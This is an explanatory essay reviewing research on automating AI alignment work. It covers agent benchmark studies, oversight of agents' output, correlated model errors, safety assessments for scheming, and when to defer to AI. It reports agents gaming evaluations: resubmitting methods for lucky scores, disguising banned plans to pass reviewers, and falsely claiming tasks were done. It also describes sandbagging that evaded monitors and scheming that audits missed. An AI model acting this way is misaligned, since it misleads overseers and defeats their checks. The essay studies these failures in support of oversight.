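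If a model refuses 60 percent of disguised harmful requests before training and 80 percent afterwards, its score is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores across the benchmarks. Unlike an ordinary average, the geometric mean is 0 if any score is 0, so an agent could not neglect one benchmark and make up for it on the others.

The researchers also prepared a benchmark that the agents never saw, and used the operating system to block access to its data. Before each training run, the agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and AI monitors checked the code for banned shortcuts and for differences from the paper. The agent could not change the description after seeing the results.

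The top method improved scores on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The methods the researchers picked for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods improved behaviour in almost all of the audits, where an AI auditor made up new situations and talked to the model for one to five turns. The improvements didn't generalise when agents had only one benchmark, so the result depends on people assembling several good benchmarks.

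In comparison runs on sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's beliefs, agents achieved only 23 and 29 percent of the possible improvement. The appendix to an earlier version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, also shows that the models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. These methods passed the check on general ability because the test was too small for a drop of less than roughly 11 to 13 points to count as significant. The later version has a more cautious title and claims only that the methods "largely" preserve general ability.

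### The comparison with 28 researchers

To compare people with the agents, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. Chen and colleagues turned each idea into a working method and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

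The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and scored above zero.

Chen and colleagues say this isn't a direct comparison, because the researchers had one attempt and couldn't revise it. A researcher who learned that her method had damaged the model's arithmetic would probably have adjusted it, as the agents could. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which makes it look better than it is. If all 150 were equally good and chance typically moved each score by 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high on average. The researchers' best score came from only a few ideas per failure, so chance would have inflated it less.

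In a result relevant to Clark's remark about research directions, Chen and colleagues found that 30 runs started from the human ideas did about as well as 30 started from ideas the agents chose. The agents may no longer need an expert to tell them where to start on this kind of problem. But agents in both groups first read a survey of published research, which people had mostly written, and relied on it heavily. On power seeking, for example, 95 percent of their methods were versions of one well-known technique. Chen and colleagues envisage people building the benchmarks, agents searching for promising methods and people refining what the agents find.

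### How much cheating went unseen?

Monitors flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods in the August study (2.4 percent) as cheating. In 26 of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Agents also imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a banned plan to get the reviewer's approval. None of the flagged methods was among those the study reports as its best.

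The count covers only the cheating that monitors found. Claude Opus 4.8, which also powered the agents, made the final decision on each flagged case. Some of the evidence came from the agents' written reasoning, where they discussed what they were doing quite openly. One called its repeated submissions "a lottery". Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring or pick out favourable runs. In other tests, agents instructed to underperform have sometimes escaped detection.

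### A weaker model trains a stronger one

In most of the August study, a strong model improved much weaker ones. Developers who delegate alignment work will also want weaker models to improve stronger ones, so Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The difference in ability was small, as Sonnet 5 scores 156 on an index of general capability and Opus 4.8 scores 158.

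Sonnet 5 could only create training data, and it had to address all ten failures at once without making any of them significantly worse. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions. The best used around 2,400 examples and brought the early version to 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent.

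Getting that close with so little data is impressive, but Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the audit score itself, so a method could score well by suiting the audit. In the experiments on small models, the audit had served as an independent test. The released model's training also had to deal with many problems that the audit doesn't cover, and the early version had already received some alignment training. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

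Automated audits can miss serious problems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites a case in which Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations failed to detect severe misalignment in a partly trained model. The model had a strong tendency to take part in a simulation of the July 2026 attack in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is only one case, but it means that a good audit score isn't enough to justify trusting a model.

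### Research questions without a score

Much alignment research has no benchmark to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on two questions from papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. One question was how to understand and control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that a model for analysing tables is receiving data unlike the data it started with. The people who graded the agents' papers had spent months on the same questions.

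Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and a separate budget for experiments. People stepped in three times, to fix a software bug, to extend the deadline by a day, and to ask for clearer writing. The original authors then reviewed the papers on the conference's 1-to-6 scale. They gave the persona paper a 2 and the table paper a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing systems and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the results came in, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first ideas were also reasonable and resembled the ones the human authors had started with.

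Both agents failed at deciding what to do with their ideas. The persona agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but committed to an approach after five. The other agent tried six approaches on small or artificial tests and dropped them all within 14 hours. It then used the remaining days to argue that no method of that type could work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

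A separate AI reviewer read the agents' drafts over about 15 rounds and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again with a better plan.

If AI systems can recognise bad research that they can't yet improve, an overseer could use them to screen work before reading it. But both papers in the study were bad, so an AI reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Kirgis and colleagues say they can't tell whether their reviewer could recognise bad research or would have rejected any paper.

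They found no significant cheating. In five cases, an assisting agent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught all five. A rerun of the table question with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software failed in similar ways, except that it spent its whole model budget in just over two days.

This study is small, covering only two questions, and may be biased in several ways. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the lead researchers also note that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The team has released the reviews so that others can judge whether the grading was fair. Stronger models have come out since the study, and the team plans to test some of them.

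The same model, Opus 4.8, powered the agents in this study and in Anthropic's August study. It beat experienced researchers' first ideas when benchmarks ranked every attempt, but produced two unpublishable papers when it had to judge for itself whether an approach was working. The lack of benchmarks may not fully explain the difference, since the tasks also differed in other ways, such as only one requiring a persuasive paper. Both graders who caught the failures had already answered the question they were grading, whereas an overseer usually delegates a question because she hasn't answered it.

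### Could agents build the score themselves?

Wen and colleagues concluded that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from having ideas to designing good evaluations. If agents could also design the evaluations, people would have less left to do. Li, Jin and colleagues, mostly from Meta, tested this in *Aligning Autoresearch* at the end of October 2026. They asked an agent to build benchmarks that measure how well AI systems do research.

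The agent, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, wrote ten tasks with reference answers and grading rules. In each of ten rounds, other models attempted the tasks, AI judges criticised the tasks, and the agent revised them. The researchers varied how much direction a person gave the agent. They looked for low scores on benchmarks that the judges had approved, because a useful benchmark must be hard enough to separate strong models from weak ones.

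The benchmark that the agent made without direction was almost useless for this purpose, because Claude Opus 5, which had no part in the revisions, scored 98 out of 100 on it. On a benchmark about whether an author's reply answers a reviewer's criticism, the score was 83.1 when the agent had a one-sentence brief and fell to 65.9 when it had detailed instructions and a chosen set of sources. On another benchmark, about avoiding research ideas that have already failed, the same change lowered the score only from 90.7 to 84.4.

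Only one run tested the agent without direction, and in that run the agent also picked its own topic. Detailed direction came with better source material, so the study doesn't separate the value of the person's instructions from that of the sources.

A benchmark may also be hard because it is broken. The AI judges caught some flaws in the drafts. In one draft, files that should have held neutral evidence gave away the answers. In another, the agent cited a book chapter but had saved a university's home page instead. The judges, like the agent, were copies of Muse Spark 1.1, so they may share its blind spots. Li and colleagues also built a test called HackBench, on which current research agents were not good enough at locating reward hacks. An overseer who relied on agents to design evaluations and check them for cheating would be giving them two jobs they still do poorly without people.

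### What the laboratories report about their own research

AI companies say their models already do a large part of their research. These claims are self-reported and cover AI research in general, most of which isn't about alignment.

Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The company used its own models to rate the work, and people still supervised what Claude led.

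OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) says the company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This figure measures how long agents ran, which may have little to do with how much they contributed. OpenAI also reports that researchers are running more experiments, but notes that they have much more computing power than before.

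OpenAI says that its agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, including on longer tasks. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and the company excluded those with uncertain outcomes. This makes sense for measuring progress, but those are the tasks on which an overseer would most need some other reason to trust the agents. Even among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. High-level planning makes up only a tiny part of what its agents produce.

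The technology news site The Decoder reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. A company in that position can speed up its research by reviewing less of what its models write, even if it has no more reason to trust them than before.

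## Why might errors in automated alignment research go unnoticed?

Sabotage is the obvious danger when people review less of what AI agents write. Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could end in disaster without any sabotage. The agents could produce research that looks convincing, persuades developers that the next system is safe, and is wrong. (If the research found no solution at all, the developers would at least know that they had failed.)

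Their argument goes as follows:

1. Before deploying a new generation of agents, developers need an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate, from all the evidence, of the probability that the new system is not scheming. It has to be calibrated as well as reassuring. If an assessor gives many systems a 99 percent chance of not scheming, about 99 in 100 of them should turn out not to be.
2. Making this estimate involves hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed.
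3. The research and the assessment will therefore contain systematic errors that reviewers miss, whether people do the work or agents trained on human feedback do it.
4. The errors will be harder to find when agents do the work.
5. Most sciences correct such errors over time, but a mistaken safety assessment may lead developers to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents have to do these tasks reliably the first time. Training them on human ratings won't achieve this, because people can approve work that is wrong.

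### What an assessment has to judge

An overall safety assessment may be a formal safety case, a risk report or one expert's opinion. If the new agents will do alignment research, the assessor also has to estimate whether people will be able to check that research well enough to judge the following generation of agents.

Researchers can't safely test a powerful system by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests or small models trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how well the results apply to the real system. An agent might correctly measure how many lies a probe detects in small models, then wrongly conclude that the probe will detect as many in the next generation. Bowkis and colleagues call this an output-level failure.

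In an aggregation-level failure, each paper's stated uncertainty is correct, but the assessor combines the papers wrongly, most likely by treating papers that share a weakness as if they were independent.

A lot of work that looks crisp depends on small judgements, so developers who try to keep the fuzzy judgements for people and give agents only crisp work may still hand over some of those judgements. An agent that searches for bad behaviour in a model has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test, how to read an ambiguous transcript and what to report. Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents eventually to invent the research methods and write the assessments, which would leave people reading the results much as a funding body reads the results of its grants.

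### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Human research contains undetected errors too. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travelled through an invisible aether, despite a lack of evidence for it. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect worse from AI agents:

- Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of. This removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't.
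- Agents may make mistakes that no person would think to look for. One might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is in a test. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so an agent could give the test away without any careless label.
- Solutions for very advanced systems may rest on arguments that people can't follow.
- Copies of one model share the same weights and training data, so they tend to make the same mistakes.
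- Agents produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and the links between thousands of results are hard to trace.

*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) estimates that ten thousand agents, each writing 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, would produce about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading 40 hours a week would get through about 100 million words a day, or roughly one ten-thousandth of that. Most of the agents' text would be intermediate work that no one needs to read. But people would then depend on summaries, and an AI system would decide what to put in them. Lermen adds that people check an automated process less carefully after its first few results turn out to be right.

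Current models make the kind of error that could mislead a reviewer. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45 percent of the time, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29 percent of samples. These errors were detected, so the figures don't show that such errors go unnoticed. Bowkis and colleagues agree that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch.

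I think the point about unfamiliar mistakes is weaker than the others, because if people and models make different mistakes, each can catch some of the other's. In the fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues, people did better than the AI system on the sentences where it was least confident. But this only helps overseers when the system's confidence indicates which outputs to check and people are competent to judge them.

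Errors could also spread from one study to others. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiments, agents tried to raise a score that human researchers had designed. Once agents design such scores themselves, a hidden flaw in one will affect every later study that tries to raise that score.

### Ten favourable papers

Bowkis and colleagues imagine an assessment based on ten papers, which all suggest that the next system isn't scheming. They give no numbers, but it is easy to add some. Suppose the assessor starts with even odds that the system is scheming, and that each favourable paper is three times likelier if it isn't. If the papers are independent, she can multiply:

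P(scheming | ten favourable papers) = 1 / (1 + 3¹⁰) = 1 / 59,050

This is about 0.002 percent.

Suppose all ten papers assume the same theory of what drives a model's behaviour. The theory has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, in which case every paper will be favourable whatever the system is like. Imagine 1,000 such cases, 500 of which involve a scheming system.

- In 100 cases the theory is wrong. All ten papers are favourable, and 50 of these systems are scheming.
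- In 450 cases the theory is right and the system isn't scheming. Assume for simplicity that the papers are then always favourable.
- In 450 cases the theory is right and the system is scheming. Each paper has a one in three chance of being favourable, so all ten are favourable in far less than one case.

That leaves 550 cases with ten favourable papers, and the system is scheming in 50 of them. The chance of scheming is therefore about 9 percent, more than 5,000 times the first answer, even though no paper misreported anything.

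More papers of the same kind would not help, because even with a hundred of them the chance of scheming would still be 9 percent. If the assessor tested the theory and reduced the chance that it is wrong from 10 to 5 percent, the chance of scheming would fall to about 5 percent. If five of the ten papers instead relied on a different theory, with an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of scheming would fall to about 1 percent.

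Complete agreement among papers can even be a bad sign. Suppose that, when the theory is right, a safe system gets a favourable paper only nine times in ten. If all of the first ten papers are favourable, the chance of scheming is 19 percent, and if all of the first 20 are, it rises to 32 percent. Honest research would usually have produced a few unfavourable results by then, so their absence suggests something is wrong with the theory.

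A real assessor wouldn't know the 10 percent figure, and might not know that the papers shared an assumption at all. Some links are easy to see, such as two papers using the same tool to read a model's internals. Others are less obvious because they come from the agents' shared training or from biases that human reviewers have in common. Checking the papers in pairs can also miss links, because three papers can depend on each other even if every pair looks independent. For example, if you toss two coins, knowing whether they match doesn't help you guess how the first one landed, but once you have also seen the second, you can work out the first.

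The links can also change suddenly. A future model might learn to influence its own training so that its goals survive, which researchers call gradient hacking. The arguments in all the papers that had assumed this was impossible would then fail at the same time.

Assuming independence doesn't always make an assessor overconfident. In some safety arguments every claim has to be true, and claims that tend to be true together then make the conclusion more likely. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) gives the exact limits for this kind of argument. If *m* claims have probabilities p₁ to pₘ, and nothing is known about how they depend on each other, then the chance that all of them are true lies between

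max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)) and the smallest of the pᵢ

If a conclusion requires ten claims to all be true, and each is 95 percent likely, the conclusion could be anywhere from 50 to 95 percent likely. If the claims are independent, it is about 60 percent likely. An assessor who knows only how likely each claim is can't tell where in that range the conclusion falls.

### How much do errors overlap in practice?

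AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 1 would mean their errors rose and fell together perfectly. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The models came from three companies, so a developer can't get independent opinions just by asking a competitor's model.

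*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found something similar with multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

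More capable models may be more likely to share mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as their capabilities improved, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Neither study tested alignment research, where the overlap could be larger or smaller, but their findings are a reason not to start by assuming that models' errors are independent.

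Safety methods may also share weaknesses. Many developers hope that if one safeguard fails, another will hold. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that this depends heavily on the safeguards failing independently. Ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time will all fail at once only one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10 percent of the time if they always fail together.

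They compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could make a technique fail. Three of the techniques fit easily into the way developers train models today: training on human ratings, training on an AI model's ratings, and weak-to-strong training. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions:

- capabilities advance very far or in sudden jumps;
- models start pretending to be aligned early in training;
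- narrow training, for instance on insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely;
- judging work turns out to be no easier than doing it;
- good behaviour in training generalises in a dangerous way.

An assessor who counted these techniques as three separate reasons for confidence would be repeating the mistake with the ten papers.

Debate looks more useful when combined with representation engineering, which finds and adjusts the patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai rate dangerous generalisation as the only condition under which both methods clearly fail. But their view that debate exposes models that pretend to be aligned relies on proofs that honest debaters can win, and nobody has shown that training reliably produces honest debaters.

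Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory", and the ratings are their own judgements. They are inconsistent about amplification, which is not prone to deception or collusion according to their summary table but is prone to both according to their text. Techniques that share a weakness also might not fail together. For example, two techniques might both struggle with a sudden jump in capabilities, but at different sizes of jump.

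### Why amplification and debate don't solve this yet

An overseer could try to split a safety assessment into questions small enough to judge, as in amplification or debate. Irving, Buhl and Pfau have worked on debate, but they and their coauthor on the argument above see two obstacles to this.

Some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy. For example, experts could disagree about how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about whether the next system is scheming, but existing methods assume that one person can answer each question clearly and correctly. Splitting a question is still worthwhile if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true of alignment research.

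Combining the answers is even harder. In the debate about prime numbers, the judge only had to add up totals and check one number. In a debate about the ten papers, a judge could examine any one of them and find nothing wrong, because each does favour safety by three to one. The mistake is multiplying the results as if they were independent. An opponent that noticed the shared theory could point it out, but the judge would then have to estimate how likely the theory was to be wrong and which papers depended on it, which are also fuzzy questions.

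Developers could instead train agents on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over. For example, they might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then ask it to design a better one. If the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent will learn to predict the results of bad tests. Developers also can't check whether the skill has carried over, because they can't reliably judge the new test. Bowkis and colleagues think better scalable oversight could help by letting people check the harder task directly, but those people would again face the problem of combining evidence.

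### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

Carlsmith is more optimistic, because he thinks people can evaluate a large part of alignment research fairly well. He divides research by how people judge it:

- In "number-go-up" research, the main question is whether a clear measurement improved. Raising a model's score on an honesty benchmark is an example.
- In "normal science", people have to interpret experiments and choose between hypotheses, but new data or mathematics can prove them wrong. He puts physics and biology here, and much of alignment research, such as experiments on how training changes a model's behaviour.
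- In "conceptual research", people can only think about the work and argue over it. Philosophy is an example, and so are long-range forecasts that nobody can check until too late.

The categories don't depend on how much insight the work takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it counts as normal science because physicists could test it.

People have a good record of judging normal science and a much weaker one with conceptual research. Alignment experiments also have advantages over those in most sciences, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model, change any part of it and repeat experiments at computer speed. Carlsmith therefore expects that developers can automate this experimental work safely if they can deal with scheming, and then use an enormous amount of it to improve the methods for judging conceptual research.

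He suggests several experiments. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reach the same results. They could write philosophical arguments with subtle mistakes and test whether AI help lets people spot them. They could also build a simulated civilisation, ask AI systems to forecast its future, and run the simulation to see which forecasts were right.

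An overseer could learn a good deal from these experiments about which methods help people judge work beyond their expertise. But the experiments all need a case where someone knows the answer, and Carlsmith admits that such cases are hardest to find for the research most like conceptual alignment work. A method that helps physicists with string theory might still fail on a safety assessment.

Carlsmith also accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one judgement of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that, for AI systems about as good as the best human researchers, people can do this without much conceptual help from AI. Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with later, more capable systems that write more of the assessments themselves. The two views are therefore closer than they first appear, and differ most on how far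 judgement can go wrong in ordinary experimental work.

### How much alignment research has to be fuzzy?

Jan Leike, who proposed automating alignment research in 2022 and now works at Anthropic, thinks developers can avoid many of the fuzzy tasks. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), an essay that predates the Bowkis paper, he points out that researchers have already made several areas measurable. They can score weak-to-strong training by the performance gap recovered, the alignment of a finished model by automated audits, and security measures by automated attacks. In other areas, he would write detailed grading rules and revise them until agents found them hard to exploit.

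For the judgements that remain, he suggests training models on examples of good research taste, or letting them try many ideas and keeping the interesting results. The models could then repeat the best experiments many times. He adds that decisions based on taste take very little of his team's time.

Leike also says his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although its scalable oversight research focused on them for a good part of 2025. The team doesn't know why, but its best guess is that reasoning doesn't help with the fuzzy tasks for which the team has correct answers, so methods that help a judge reason can't do much.

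Leike's proposals would probably make agents much more productive, but they are less convincing as protection against shared errors. Repeating an experiment shows whether its result was luck, but it won't reveal a mistake if every copy of a model misreads the experiment in the same way. A judgement that takes very little time can also determine the outcome, as when an assessor concludes that there is enough evidence to deploy a system. Leike himself calls the automated audits "very imperfect", and Anthropic's audits have since missed severe misalignment in a partly trained model.

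A reader's comment under the essay makes the related objection that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other, and that research by one model or a few similar ones would lose much of that self-correction. The commenter also doubts that people can find the fuzzy judgements and check them separately, because an agent makes dozens of them whenever it writes code or chooses what to plot.

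Leike's strongest reply is that developers need only a system about as good as they are at alignment research, whose work they should be able to read and understand, and don't have to align a superintelligence directly. If so, arguments that no one can follow become a problem only later, when such systems can help with it. But shared errors and the volume of research could cause problems well before then.

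### Could the proposed remedies catch the errors?

Bowkis and colleagues suggest condensing a large body of research into a few new papers that people have time to read. One agent would write the papers, and a second would use them to predict the conclusions of the original research. Better predictions would earn a higher score. This is more reliable than asking an agent to pick out the most important papers, which requires trusting its choice. The assessor would also have fewer papers to combine, and so fewer hidden links to worry about.

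However, the score measures only how well the summary matches the research. If a thousand papers share a false assumption, a summary that repeats it will predict their conclusions very well. The method would help most if the summary made the assumption easier for a reader to see, but the score doesn't reward that.

They also propose seeded-error tests, in which one team has an agent hide mistakes in a set of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. Developers would learn which mistakes their reviewers miss. Suppose the reviewers find 80 of 100 planted errors, along with 40 errors that the agents made by accident. If accidental errors are as easy to find as planted ones, there were about 50 of them and ten remain. If reviewers catch them only half as often, there were about 100 and 60 remain. Agents trained to please reviewers will tend to make the errors that reviewers miss,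 so the estimate of ten is probably too low. The tests are still worth running, because a team that can't find planted errors shouldn't trust its reviews.

Several other proposals deal with combining evidence. Developers could draw a network showing which results depend on which assumptions, as some engineers do for safety cases. This works for links that people know about. Developers could also test whether agents can correctly estimate joint probabilities for past events that influenced each other, which would at least measure the right skill.

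A different approach is to check whether the human staff still understand their own work. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose that independent experts regularly choose a piece of research, such as a change to how a company trains its models, and question the people responsible for it:

1. The auditors study the work and prepare questions before telling the team. They then give the team too little notice to learn what it should already know.
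2. The team explains the design, the decisions and the results without help from AI. At least one person has to be able to answer on each important aspect. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, beyond what the field already understands.
3. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company has to pause any release that depends on the work until the team can show that it understands it. Repeated failures lead to wider restrictions.

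Auditors wouldn't need to question everyone. If a quarter of all projects would fail an audit, 17 audits chosen at random have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 percent would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance.

Some evidence suggests that people are paying less attention. Bodkin and colleagues studied public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by 64 percent for changes with detectable AI use and by 54 percent for other changes, some of which may also have involved AI. Regular contributors were submitting far more code by then. Fewer comments per line don't prove that reviewers understood less, and companies may review their private code differently. But Anthropic's definition of work that Claude "leads" requires only that a person supervise and approve it, which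 someone can do without understanding it.

No company has tried comprehension audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues recognise that competition could push companies to weaken the audits, and that auditors who depend on a company for access may hesitate to fail that company. They also say the audits' grading rules are immature.

The audits would directly address the problems of volume and careless approval, but they test whether people understand the work, not whether it is right. A team could explain all ten papers perfectly and still believe the same mistaken theory. The audits should work better against arguments that people can't follow. A team that couldn't explain such an argument would fail, and the company would have to stop relying on the argument even if it was correct.

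## When would it be reasonable to defer to AI systems, and does trust carry down a chain?

When a company's staff can't explain a piece of AI research, the company can refuse to rely on it or it can defer. Deferring means letting AI systems do certain work or make certain decisions without a human check that could catch a bad result. A company can start deferring without deciding to. In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, Clymer (2025) imagines a researcher whose AI agents finish 10,000 four-hour tasks every day. She still has to press "approve" before the company deploys anything, but she wouldn't know if the agents were making up safety results.

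### Automated research and hand-off

Carlsmith uses the term "alignment MVP" for AI that safely does every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. The idea comes from Leike, and MVP stands for "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. Hand-off is a further step, after which people no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring the research is safe or good.

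Developers could have an alignment MVP without handing off. The agents might run a whole research programme without waiting for anyone, while people read the results as they appear and step in only when something looks wrong. Carlsmith thinks human supervision could in principle remain useful even for systems well above human level.

He thinks developers should aim for an alignment MVP before trying to build an aligned superintelligence. The MVP is no harder to build, so anyone who could build an aligned superintelligence without help could build the MVP first and use its help. The MVP may also be the only one people can build without help. Developers already take this approach to capabilities, since nobody expects people to design a superintelligence by hand.

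The plan could still fail if no amount of research at the level of the best humans is enough, if developers give a capable system too little time and computing power, or if they can't safely get good research out of it. Carlsmith worries less that AI systems will lack the ability to do this research, because a system able to escape human control could probably do alignment research too. It would eventually need to if it wanted successors that shared its goals.

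### What deference requires

Ryan Greenblatt sets out conditions for going all the way in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026). Under full deference, AI systems do almost all the work of building and aligning their successors. They also deal with outside dangers, such as a rival's misaligned AI, and decide on strategy. If they turned out to be seriously misaligned, people would no longer be able to stop them. He wants the systems to meet three conditions:

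1. They aren't scheming.
2. They work hard and competently on tasks that no one can check.
3. They have sound judgement, even on questions where good feedback never arrives.

A system could meet the first condition and fail the others. It might be careless with work it expects no one to check. Or it might try as hard as it can and still misjudge the situation, for example by spending a month perfecting its honesty tests when it should have postponed the next increase in capability.

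Greenblatt mostly sets scheming aside and asks how developers could test for other problems. One of his ideas is to train several copies of a model, some with careful graders and some with careless ones, and then judge all the copies with the best graders available. If careless grading produces much worse behaviour, developers should expect bad behaviour on tasks where even their best grading is poor. If it makes little difference, they have some reason to hope that good behaviour extends to those tasks.

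Greenblatt also suggests asking a model to reproduce conceptual research that MIRI and others never published. The model can't have memorised the results, and the people who did the work can judge its attempt. Long projects are the main obstacle, because a fast system might do several years' worth of human work in a trial lasting weeks, but people might need years to tell whether the work was good. He expects such tests to guide improvements but not to provide a high level of assurance.

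He proposes aiming for systems that match top human experts in safety research and judgement. One objection is that these experts disagree sharply, so at least some of them must have poor judgement about the most important questions. He replies that several well-known researchers with very different views would all be good enough, and that bad choices might make the work about five times slower. This is reassuring if mistakes only cause delays. But some of the disagreement is about whether current methods can work at all, and a system that is wrong about that might never reach a solution.

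Greenblatt would defer to systems only slightly more capable than the minimum needed, because they are easier to oversee and less likely to scheme. Waiting for a faster system would gain little. If people need several months to prepare for deference, it hardly matters whether the system then works 20 or 500 times faster than they do.

People could also defer only on some tasks. If a system is reliable at experiments but poor at strategy, they can keep making strategic decisions themselves until a later system is better at strategy. This is slower, and competition might make it hard to sustain.

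### Comparing AI systems with the people they would replace

Clymer asks the narrower question of whether replacing human overseers with AI would be safer than keeping them. He says it would if the AI system is more capable than those people in every way that matters for the task, and more trustworthy. He calls a system trustworthy if its behaviour in tests represents its behaviour in use in every respect that matters for safety.

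He expects capability to be the easier condition to check. Researchers could work alongside the system for months and see who turns out to be right. They could also remove a year of safety research from its training data and see whether it rediscovers the results. Trustworthiness is harder to establish because many things, above all scheming, can make tests misleading.

He includes human failings in his comparison. People leak secrets, miss alarms and approve work they haven't understood, so keeping them in charge isn't automatically the cautious choice. The researcher with 10,000 results a day may add very little safety.

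However, an AI system could be safer than its human overseers and still be dangerous. Clymer says he isn't trying to estimate the absolute risk. If both options seem likely to end badly, a developer can use the comparison to identify the less bad one, but it should also look for a third, such as stopping. Greenblatt similarly suggests deferring once that looks better than the alternatives, and he warns that a developer running out of time may reach that point while the risk is still extreme.

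### Ten steps in a row

An overseer will probably end up trusting more than one AI system, since the first may build a more capable successor, which may build another. To trust the whole chain, she needs reason to believe that the first system is trustworthy and that any trustworthy system in the chain will build a trustworthy successor. This is an argument by induction. If both claims hold, she doesn't have to examine the later systems herself.

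Clymer illustrates this with an AI system that imitates a good researcher doing three months of work. Copies of it build and check a system that imitates the same researcher working for six months, and later systems imitate a year of work, then two years, and eventually decades. The people at the start could not control the final systems, in the sense of making harmful actions impossible. Clymer argues those people could still trust the final systems, because each system tests its successor on short tasks before trusting it with longer ones.

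In the chain of proof-based agents, logic forced each successor to accept weaker axioms. Nothing forces trust to decline here, but each step can go wrong. Suppose the first system is trustworthy, the steps are independent, and nothing later repairs a failure. The chance that a chain of ten steps stays sound is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 if each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, and

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 if each step succeeds 99 percent of the time.

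For a 99 percent chance that ten steps all succeed, each step has to succeed about 99.9 percent of the time. Showing that a step is that reliable would take an enormous number of trials, and a developer may get only one attempt at each. The steps may also depend on each other. If every generation uses the same test for scheming, the test may miss the same fault each time.

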